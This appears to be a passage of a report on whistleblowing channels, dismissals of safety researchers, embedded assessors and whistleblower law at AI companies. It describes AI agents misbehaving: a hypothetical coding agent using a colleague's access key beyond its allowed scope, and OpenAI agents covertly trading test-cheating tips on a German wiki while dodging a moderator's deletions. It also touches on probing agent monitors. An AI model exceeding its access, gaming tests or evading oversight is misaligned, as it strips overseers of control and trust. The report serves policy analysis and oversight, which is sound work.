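| Where to take it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Preferably normal work discussions, otherwise Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who examines it | Usually investigators from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with experts in the subject |
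| Time limits | Acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days | None |
| Possible result | A finding and disciplinary action | No change, or escalation to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee |

OpenAI staff can report either kind of concern anonymously through the Integrity Line, and Compliance can use it to ask them questions without learning who they are. Staff may also go to a government agency without telling OpenAI first.

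The safety procedure is the weaker of the two. OpenAI describes it as a review rather than a formal investigation, to check whether the right people are making a decision with enough information. This makes some sense, because competent people often disagree about safety and a compliance officer cannot settle a technical argument. But the two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had already reached the right people. A review could have confirmed that the executives knew about the concern and had made a decision, then ended without anyone reconsidering that decision.

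The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, had criticised OpenAI's earlier policy. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new policy wholly or partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received them. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance and the new time limits, though the limits appear only in the procedure for misconduct. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had pointed out a conflict of interest in the old policy, under which reports went through the legal team that would have to defend the company. AIWI still found no right of appeal and no clear independence from executives.

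OpenAI forbids retaliation and defines it fairly broadly, to include reducing someone's responsibilities or deliberately isolating them. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", but a manager who wanted to punish someone discreetly would probably do it through an appraisal and describe it as honest feedback. For certain kinds of misconduct report, including complaints of retaliation, OpenAI may ask the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes whether anyone has retaliated, which is too early to reveal most missed promotions.

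### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic published a narrow whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees, board members and, apparently, outside research partners can report anonymously through NAVEX, an external reporting tool. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer.

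The officer should understand the problem and can act on it. But the officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to train or release a model (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), so an employee who believes a release broke the policy may be reporting it to the person who approved it. The route through the president helps only if the employee realises that the officer may have approved the release.

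Anthropic prohibits retaliation. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had set penalties for people who retaliate and had a documented procedure for investigating complaints of retaliation. It also promised to check compliance with the reporting policy through internal and external reviews, a commitment that AIWI considered a first among leading AI companies.

The channel covers breaches of a policy that Anthropic writes, so Anthropic can change what counts as a breach. In February 2026, it revised the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Employees can still argue for a pause, but they can no longer report the failure to pause as a breach.

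Anthropic has two other channels for safety concerns, according to its Transparency Hub (updated July 2026). One is an emergency alert system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, and the other is a forum where staff can raise general concerns and suggest improvements. Internal policies that had not been published as of December 2025 cover other kinds of misconduct.

### What the other companies disclose

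Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. Most of what outsiders know comes from codes of conduct, described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), and from the companies' survey answers. Microsoft addresses whistleblowing in its AI safety framework.

| Company | Who can report, and what | Where reports go | Anonymous? | Promise against retaliation |
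|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers and research partners, on legal breaches and safety concerns | An ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR, the board or an outside party | Yes, with technical safeguards | Bans listed penalties, including exclusion from meetings and blacklisting |
| Meta | Employees, on concerns under its code of conduct | Channels in the code, including an online integrity line | Yes | A general ban |
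| xAI | Employees, on legal breaches | A manager, HR, the legal department or a government agency | Yes, with no technical safeguards specified | A general ban that names no penalties |
| Microsoft | Staff, on its safety framework and how the company applies it | Its existing channels for concerns | Yes | Protection from retaliation |

At Google DeepMind, the board or its audit committee shares responsibility for the reporting system with the legal, compliance and HR departments. At xAI, the compliance or legal department is responsible. Both companies told the institute that their investigators could open an inquiry into senior managers without management's approval. Meta's code describes how the company investigates reports, but the separate whistleblower policy it refers to is not public.

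Google DeepMind reported the most generous time limits: acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and a result within 90. If it misses them, staff may take the matter to a regulator or another outside party. Outsiders cannot check these answers against the internal policies, but an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands put Google, the parent company, in the bottom three, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*.

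### Conflicting scores

In July 2025, AIWI and more than 30 supporters began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) reports that five of the six companies it examined had not done so: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. None of the six published regular figures on how many reports it received, what it did about them or how many people complained of retaliation.

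AIWI was rating openness, so a company could have passed by publishing a poor policy. Publishing still helps staff, because they can read the rules without asking anyone. One insider told AIWI that asking about the procedures felt "uncomfortable". A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took the whistleblowing training.

Two later comparisons gave almost opposite results for OpenAI and xAI. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including how well each one supports speaking up. On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others received 10% or less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Google scored 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0.

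The difference comes mainly from what each group read. Stelling and colleagues looked only at safety frameworks. xAI promises whistleblower protection in its framework, while OpenAI sets out most of its protections in a separate document. The institute looked at whistleblowing policies and the companies' survey answers. Its scores are more useful to an employee deciding whether to report something, but the institute was sometimes too trusting. It gave OpenAI full marks for protecting responsible disclosures to the media, although OpenAI's answer mentioned only government agencies. OpenAI's 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct and recognises protected public disclosures only in its EU terms.

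The institute gave every company zero for both the right to appeal against the result of an investigation and monitoring for retaliation in the year after one closes. Some low scores may reflect secrecy more than bad rules. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a later review of what seven AI companies disclose, found wide differences in what staff could report, how well the companies protected them and how independent the reviewers were. Secrecy may also have affected these findings.

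The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives the latest grades for governance and accountability, a category in which three of the four measures concern whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It had earlier described the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who wrote a book about the company. According to a British member of Parliament, she faced a fine of US$50,000 each time she breached an order that Meta had obtained against her. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. Although the case was not about AI, Meta's AI staff can see what happened to a former employee who criticised the company.

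In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic appear to remain the only two of AIWI's original six companies with published policies, and Anthropic's is still partial. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades do not reflect OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence against self-policing.

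### Expecting subtle penalties

One insider told AIWI that using an official channel would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This is very weak evidence. AIWI drew on interviews and an anonymous survey but did not say how many people took part, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The insider was also describing what they expected, not what had happened to anyone who reported a concern.

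The expectation is plausible, though, because dissenters at the nuclear regulator reported similar penalties. A company could test it fairly cheaply by comparing people who had used its channels with similar colleagues on appraisals, pay and promotions over the next two years. The comparison would have to leave out people who reported anonymously.

Better figures exist for people who report financial wrongdoing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to AIWI, about 75% of those with successful cases in 2021 had first raised the problem internally, and people who had reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, therefore urges great caution about internal channels. The 95% is less alarming than it looks, because most people start internally, and an employer cannot easily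 punish someone for an SEC report it doesn't know about.

AIWI recommends that employees get independent legal advice before they escalate a high-stakes concern. That is sensible for someone accusing an executive of deceiving a regulator, but it would take too long for a small overstep by an AI agent, and few engineers would bother.

### An agent uses a credential nobody gave it

Suppose an engineer asks an in-house coding agent to fix a failing test. The fix works, but the engineer sees in the log that the agent could not open a storage service, found a colleague's access key in an old file and used it to log in. The agent read one file there and changed nothing. It exceeded its authorised scope but did not clearly break any law or published policy.

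At OpenAI the engineer would first have to decide what kind of concern this is. It would probably count as an AI safety concern rather than misconduct, unless an employee deliberately let the AI agent use the key. The company lists "improper system access" and bypassing access controls as misconduct, which seem to fit, but misconduct means conduct by people. That includes OpenAI's "agents", which in this policy evidently means humans acting for the company.

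OpenAI would then prefer the engineer to raise the matter with the team that runs the agent. The report could easily stall there, because the fix worked, nothing was damaged and the team has no deadline for replying. The engineer could then go to Compliance, by name or anonymously, and Compliance would consult experts. If it found that the team had knowingly accepted the behaviour, it could close the review as a business decision. The engineer could not appeal, and the policy does not require anyone to pause the agent in the meantime. OpenAI's newer rules for pausing runs might work better, since they list attempts to get around a boundary as a reason to escalate.

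At Anthropic the engineer would have to choose among three channels. The emergency system is for potentially harmful uses of Anthropic's services, a category that does not obviously include an in-house agent reading one file. The anonymous channel would send the report to an officer with real authority, but the engineer would need to suspect a breach of a policy about catastrophic risks. Using a single borrowed key probably doesn't breach that policy, and the officer could correctly say so.

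The remaining option is the forum for general concerns. It suits small problems, and colleagues who have seen the same thing could say so there. But Anthropic's public description does not identify anyone who must respond, so a post might receive sympathetic comments but no decision. Anthropic and OpenAI may have internal rules that deal with this.

Either company could avoid most of these delays by treating any use of an unassigned credential as a security fault, whether or not it caused harm. The engineer would then report the key without having to argue about whether the model was dangerous. The security team could cancel the key within minutes without stopping the whole project, and the agent's owner would have to explain in writing why the agent had looked for a key.

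## OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 and the arrival of outside assessors

Some safety staff at AI companies regularly talk to outside experts whom their employer has invited to examine its models. They can do this safely only if they know what they may share. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny this and call the company's reasons pretexts. By mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. The assessors will depend on people in jobs like Korbak's for much of what they learn.

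### What OpenAI told the three

Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can detect a model's misconduct by reading its written reasoning. Both helped with the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which carried out the outside investigation with Redwood Research. Balesni was also trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

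On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. Each also posted an account of what OpenAI had told them. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports Korbak's and Wang's accounts, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes Balesni's.

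| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no examples and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them |
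| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |

The accusation against Wang is quite different from the other two, and by her own account it had nothing to do with outside evaluators. OpenAI could be right about one of the three and wrong about another, although people arguing publicly about the accusations have mostly treated them as a group.

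In the letter, the three also denied leaking to The Information for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had harmed their work. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside assessors, to preserve monitorability, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The word "accessing" fits what Wang says the company told her. A spokesperson later described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. But OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken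 or how it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

On 9 October OpenAI said publicly that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. It also said that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026).

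More details emerged later that month. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). Greenblatt was then at Redwood and had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspected that model designs had been leaked to an outside expert.

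The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Many people use the setting out of habit, to limit what a thief or hacker could read. An employer still has good reason to object when staff discuss sensitive work in chats that erase themselves, even if nobody reveals a secret. The erased messages might also have cleared the researchers.

### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that the three had done valuable safety work and that OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI has not disputed that Korbak's job included talking to METR. It also says it agrees with the letter's recommendations.

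OpenAI and the three people it dismissed disagree about whether the three broke any rules and why they were dismissed. OpenAI says a thorough investigation came first, while the three describe abrupt dismissals with little explanation. OpenAI also refers to "clear policies", while the three wrote that policies for the Hugging Face inquiry "were being developed in real time". Both descriptions of the policies could be accurate if OpenAI had a clear general rule on confidential information but had not worked out how it applied to investigators the company had invited in.

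OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke or who decided to dismiss them. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked about several of these points in a letter of 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December, and a letter from members of Congress cannot compel one.

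The members of Congress called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say they were doing authorised work and did not set out to expose anything. This difference may matter legally, because whistleblower laws generally cover particular kinds of disclosure.

### Why outsiders cannot settle the motive

Proof that the three had broken a rule would not show why OpenAI dismissed them. A company can use a real breach as a pretext for removing a critic, or it can dismiss a critic for a breach that would have got anyone fired. Telling which happened here requires knowing whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for the same conduct, and only OpenAI has the records needed to establish that.

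The timing fits both accounts. According to a CNBC report summarised by Bot Mutiny, all three had posted in September about safety concerns or in favour of slowing AI development, and OpenAI dismissed them around the end of that month. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing, and the company did not dismiss them all. OpenAI also had reasons to tighten security. The Information had published its article on 1 September, and Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

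After a leak and an alleged bugging, OpenAI may have started to enforce rules it used to ignore. If so, it did dismiss the three for security reasons, and they were also right that the company's norms had shifted without warning. No published evidence confirms this, but it would explain why both sides seem so sure of their case.

Several kinds of evidence would help to establish the motive:

- **Written reasons from the time of the dismissals.** A document that identified dates, files and rules would give the three something definite to answer. Reasons that OpenAI wrote after the public criticism would be less reliable.
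- **Comparable breaches.** OpenAI's explanation would be stronger if it had also dismissed people outside the safety teams for opening an executive's email or discussing unreleased models in disappearing chats. If it had only warned them, retaliation would look more likely.
- **The date the investigation began.** An inquiry that started with a leak, before the September posts, would favour OpenAI. One that started just after the posts would favour the researchers, without proving their case.
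- **An independent review.** The reviewer would need to read the messages that survive, the policies as they stood at the time and the correspondence of the people who made the decision.

An independent review would be the most useful of these because it could bring the others together. The Robodebt inquiries show how much internal emails can reveal about a decision, but those inquiries had legal powers and reported years later. Even a reviewer with good access may remain unsure, as the nuclear regulator's inspector general did when examining dissenters' appraisals. No independent review of OpenAI's dismissals had become public by early December.

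### Colleagues may fall silent either way

A chilling effect occurs when people stop doing something useful and permitted because they fear a penalty. It depends on what they believe, so a fair dismissal can have the same effect as an unfair one.

Suppose Korbak had sent METR a file he had no right to share, and OpenAI had proof. His colleagues have not seen the file. They know that he talked to METR and then lost his job, so it is safest for them to talk to METR less. Following the rules would have kept them safe, but they cannot tell which rule he broke.

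The three wrote in their letter that if normal conduct can suddenly lead to dismissal, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is", and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work as they had before. Their account is plausible but not strong evidence, because they no longer work at OpenAI and want to show that the company treated them badly. No survey of OpenAI's staff has tested it.

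OpenAI could find out with regular anonymous surveys like the nuclear regulator's. It could also count how often staff raise safety concerns or contact assessors, and compare the figures with those from before October. A fall would be ambiguous, like any low count of reports, but it would be worth asking staff why.

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to deter employees from leaking model designs, which are valuable to competitors and may be dangerous in the wrong hands. But a vague accusation also deters conversations the company wants staff to have. The reported phone checks may deter even more people, including those who only want to ask an outside expert whether something they have seen is worrying.

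### What an employer can disclose

Privacy, trade secrets and the prospect of a lawsuit all limit what a company can publish about a dismissal. It can still explain a good deal without discussing anyone's conduct in detail. OpenAI could tell its staff:

- whether ordinary contact with METR broke any rule
- what they may share with outside assessors, which messaging apps they may use and who decides in doubtful cases
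- how many people it has dismissed for mishandling information in recent years, and how many of them had raised safety concerns
- whether anyone outside the researchers' line of management reviewed the decision.

The second of these would probably help most. For example, a rule could let staff discuss any incident log with an assessor on the company's own messaging system, but require approval before they discuss an unreleased model's design. Most people could then work much as before, whatever they thought of the dismissals.

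OpenAI could also give the three a specific written explanation and let them decide whether to publish it. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with its concerns, which at least partly answers the privacy objection in his case.

OpenAI's public statements did less than this. Its denial that it punishes people for speaking up may reassure employees who already trust the company, but it does not help anyone stay within the rules. Its claim that the misconduct went beyond what the three had disclosed may have made things worse, since colleagues learned that OpenAI objected to something else but not what it was. The company may have been trying to defend its decision without embarrassing the people involved, but rumours were already circulating inside OpenAI. The three mention one about a memo to the board that the company had never raised with them.

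### The September dispute over a German wiki

A month before the dismissals, unnamed OpenAI employees had complained of pressure to keep quiet about another incident involving the company's agents. While working on a web research test, the agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German site about programming, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, many containing tips on cheating in the test, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

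A moderator of the wiki noticed the edits on 2 June and removed them as spam, but the agents carried on. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, says the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The moderator could see the overreach and clean up after it, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

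The agents' activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. The independent researchers who later uncovered the incident found that visitors linked to OpenAI had come to the site before the edits stopped. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at the company knew about the agents more than two months before the researchers published their findings on 4 September.

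Reuters reported the story the same day, and its sources made several separate allegations:

| Allegation | Who allegedly did it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew about the incident for weeks and kept it secret | OpenAI officials | Did not say when it had learned of the incident |
| Employees who knew about it came under pressure to keep quiet | Executives | Denied that its lawyers had pressured employees |
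| Investigators who wanted a wider inquiry met resistance | Others in the company, including legal advisers | Called it false that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident" |

OpenAI's denials are narrower than the allegations. They concern its lawyers, but the employees Nolan quoted blamed executives for the pressure to keep quiet. The alleged resistance was also to a wider inquiry into similar activity, which a legal team could have opposed without discouraging an investigation of the wiki itself.

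The allegations have weaknesses too. All the employees were anonymous, and the public accounts do not quote any message ordering them to keep quiet. Both sides could be describing the same conversations. A lawyer may advise against widening an inquiry because its findings could be used in a lawsuit, and an investigator may hear this as an order to stop looking.

OpenAI argued that the wiki incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for deciding which incidents to publish. It had reported the incident to the European Commission, which confirmed receiving the report but would not say when. However, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack and that it had refused to answer.

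No published account links Korbak, Wang or Balesni to the Reuters report. OpenAI's employees may make the connection anyway, because they read about colleagues talking to journalists in September and about dismissals over sensitive information in October.

### Assessors who work inside the company

An embedded assessor works for an outside body but has access to an AI company's systems, documents and staff similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR carried out the first such assessment of a leading AI company in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's in-house agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. The inquiry at OpenAI that summer was the second embedded assessment of a leading AI company.

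Anthropic announced a longer arrangement on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally).

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
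|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have access like an employee's | Each assessor works within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can request one |
| Power to stop a system | None reported | None reported |

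Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so the terms for METR are the best it offers.

The two companies' redaction terms could be similar or very different, depending on how the contracts define confidential information. Almost everything inside an AI company is confidential in the ordinary sense. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to redact and say that assessors should tell readers whether any removed material affects their conclusions. They also recommend detailed reports at least every three months. At that rate, an assessor's public report would come too late to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

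The three dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR. The agreement is good evidence that OpenAI did not want to keep METR out altogether, but it does not show how freely staff will talk to the assessors.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government inspectors with offices inside large banks. METR's staff have similar daily access. But American bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and they report to a supervisor that can order a bank to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to it, and it can only advise.

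Charnock and colleagues say assessors could escalate a serious finding to a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, or the government. None of these routes would let assessors stop a system themselves. Companies have some reason to withhold that power. An assessor who misunderstands a test could halt important work, and companies might respond by giving assessors less access. A compromise would be to let assessors send the same urgent alert as an automated monitor, so that OpenAI's 30-minute rule would apply to their warnings too.

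Assessors could also help before anything goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues want them to check whether staff review and escalate alerts properly. An assessor who read the June alert about OpenAI's agents could have asked, without worrying about delaying a colleague's project, why the test was still running.

### Do outside assessors escape career risk?

An assessor avoids the most direct risk because the AI company does not pay their salary, write their appraisal or decide on their promotion. An employee who criticises a release may later have their pay reviewed by the executives behind it. Assessors are therefore probably more willing to put unwelcome findings in writing.

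But the assessors' employers depend on continued access. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that it had to stay on good terms with the company. METR and Redwood acknowledged that such worries had affected some of their editing. Working at both Anthropic and OpenAI makes METR less dependent on either, although a reputation for harsh reports could end its access to both. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It had future access to protect, since OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors, though any organisation might decline to discuss another's personnel decisions.

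Krueger would prefer dozens of investigators with no relationship with the company and as much time and access as they need. They would be more independent, but no company is likely to admit them voluntarily, so they would probably need a legal right of access. They would also start with little knowledge of the company's systems. Assessors need to spend time inside a company to learn its systems, which is the main argument for embedding them.

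Individual assessors may also want to work for an AI company later. Balesni helped to found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Such moves spread expertise, but an assessor who hopes to be hired has a reason to soften criticism. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods in assessors' contracts to protect trade secrets. A ban of about a year on joining the assessed company would also make this conflict of interest less likely.

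The most serious limit on assessors is that they need employees to talk to them. They can read logs on their own, but they have to know which logs exist and which are missing. The investigators at OpenAI did not receive a fuller set of logs until their last visit. An employee who knows the systems can quickly point out such a gap if they feel free to speak.

Korbak did this sort of work for METR, and he says OpenAI dismissed him because of how he did it. Whether or not his account is right, the next person in his position may answer every question accurately but volunteer nothing. Assessors might not notice, because they would still receive polite and prompt replies.

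An agreement between the company and the assessor could protect these conversations. It could let assessors approach any employee without a manager's permission, and require someone outside the employee's management line to approve any penalty for what the employee told an assessor. The company should also tell the assessor about any such penalty, and the assessor should be free to report it. The agreement would not protect employees who leaked secrets to a competitor or a journalist, but those who answered an assessor's questions honestly would no longer have to guess how their employer would later view their answers.

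## Laws that protect AI staff who raise concerns

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects some AI employees who report a serious danger to a manager or to the government, but it does not protect reports to an outside assessor. European rules are broader in several ways, but neither set of rules gives much help to an employee who reports a small overstep by an AI agent.

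### Who can report under SB 53, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above US$500 million have extra duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, reports that only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold in January 2026. That month, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, also listed Google and Anthropic among the companies subject to Californian and EU rules. Employees may therefore have trouble finding out whether the law applies to their employer.

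SB 53 gives its strongest rights to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents for this purpose:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property
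- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The term "covered employees" could be read broadly to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly to mean only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that the courts may have to decide.

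California's AI safety law does not cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. A panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed.

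A covered employee can report a danger even if the company has broken no law, but they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than US$1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

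The employee doesn't have to be right, but must make a judgement few people could make with confidence. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, nor would a cyberattack directed by a human, however large.

Reporting a breach of the law is easier. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry.

| | Danger, with no breach of law | Breach of law |
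|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees of frontier developers | Any employee in California |
| What they must have reasonable cause to believe | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | The company has broken a state or federal law, including SB 53 |
| Whom they can tell | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |

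SB 53 made this general protection more useful because it gave companies new duties, and staff can report breaches of them. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. An OpenAI employee in any job who had evidence of this could report it to the Attorney General without having to estimate how many deaths it might cause.

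This route has the same weakness as Anthropic's own channel, because the company writes the framework and can drop a commitment from it. It only has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### The anonymous channel

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reports a monthly update on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

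These duties set time limits that OpenAI's published procedure for AI safety concerns lacks, but only for reports that meet the law's test. They also make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report. The law does not require the company to pause anything while it investigates.

Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a breach of SB 53, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is a stricter standard. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and punished, and have no claim under SB 53. The law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who sent a report, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel.

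From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed.

### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the penalty, a standard known as "preponderance of the evidence". The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

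The nuclear regulator's inspector general could not establish why dissenters' appraisal scores had fallen. Under SB 53, once an employee had shown that reporting a concern played some part in the lower score, that uncertainty would count against the employer.

A court can also order the company to halt the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding, the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An employee who wins the case may recover legal fees.

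The maximum fine is only US$10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, which is 0.002% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. Damages could be much higher because AI employees receive so much of their pay in shares. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about US$557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Ganz and Koch think employees could probably recover lost shares but want the law to make this explicit. They also recommend temporary permission to stay in the country for foreign employees, who can lose their visas along with their jobs and then struggle to pursue a case. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for stronger protection.

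A lawsuit against xAI shows why a right to report danger matters. Former xAI engineer Devin Kim says the company dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief its leaders on AI safety. SB 53 was not yet in force, so he sued under existing California law and had to present his warning about future danger as a warning about lawbreaking. His complaint argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI did not immediately comment, and no court had ruled on his claims when the case was reported in June 2026. By then the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had appointed him president.

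### The European rules

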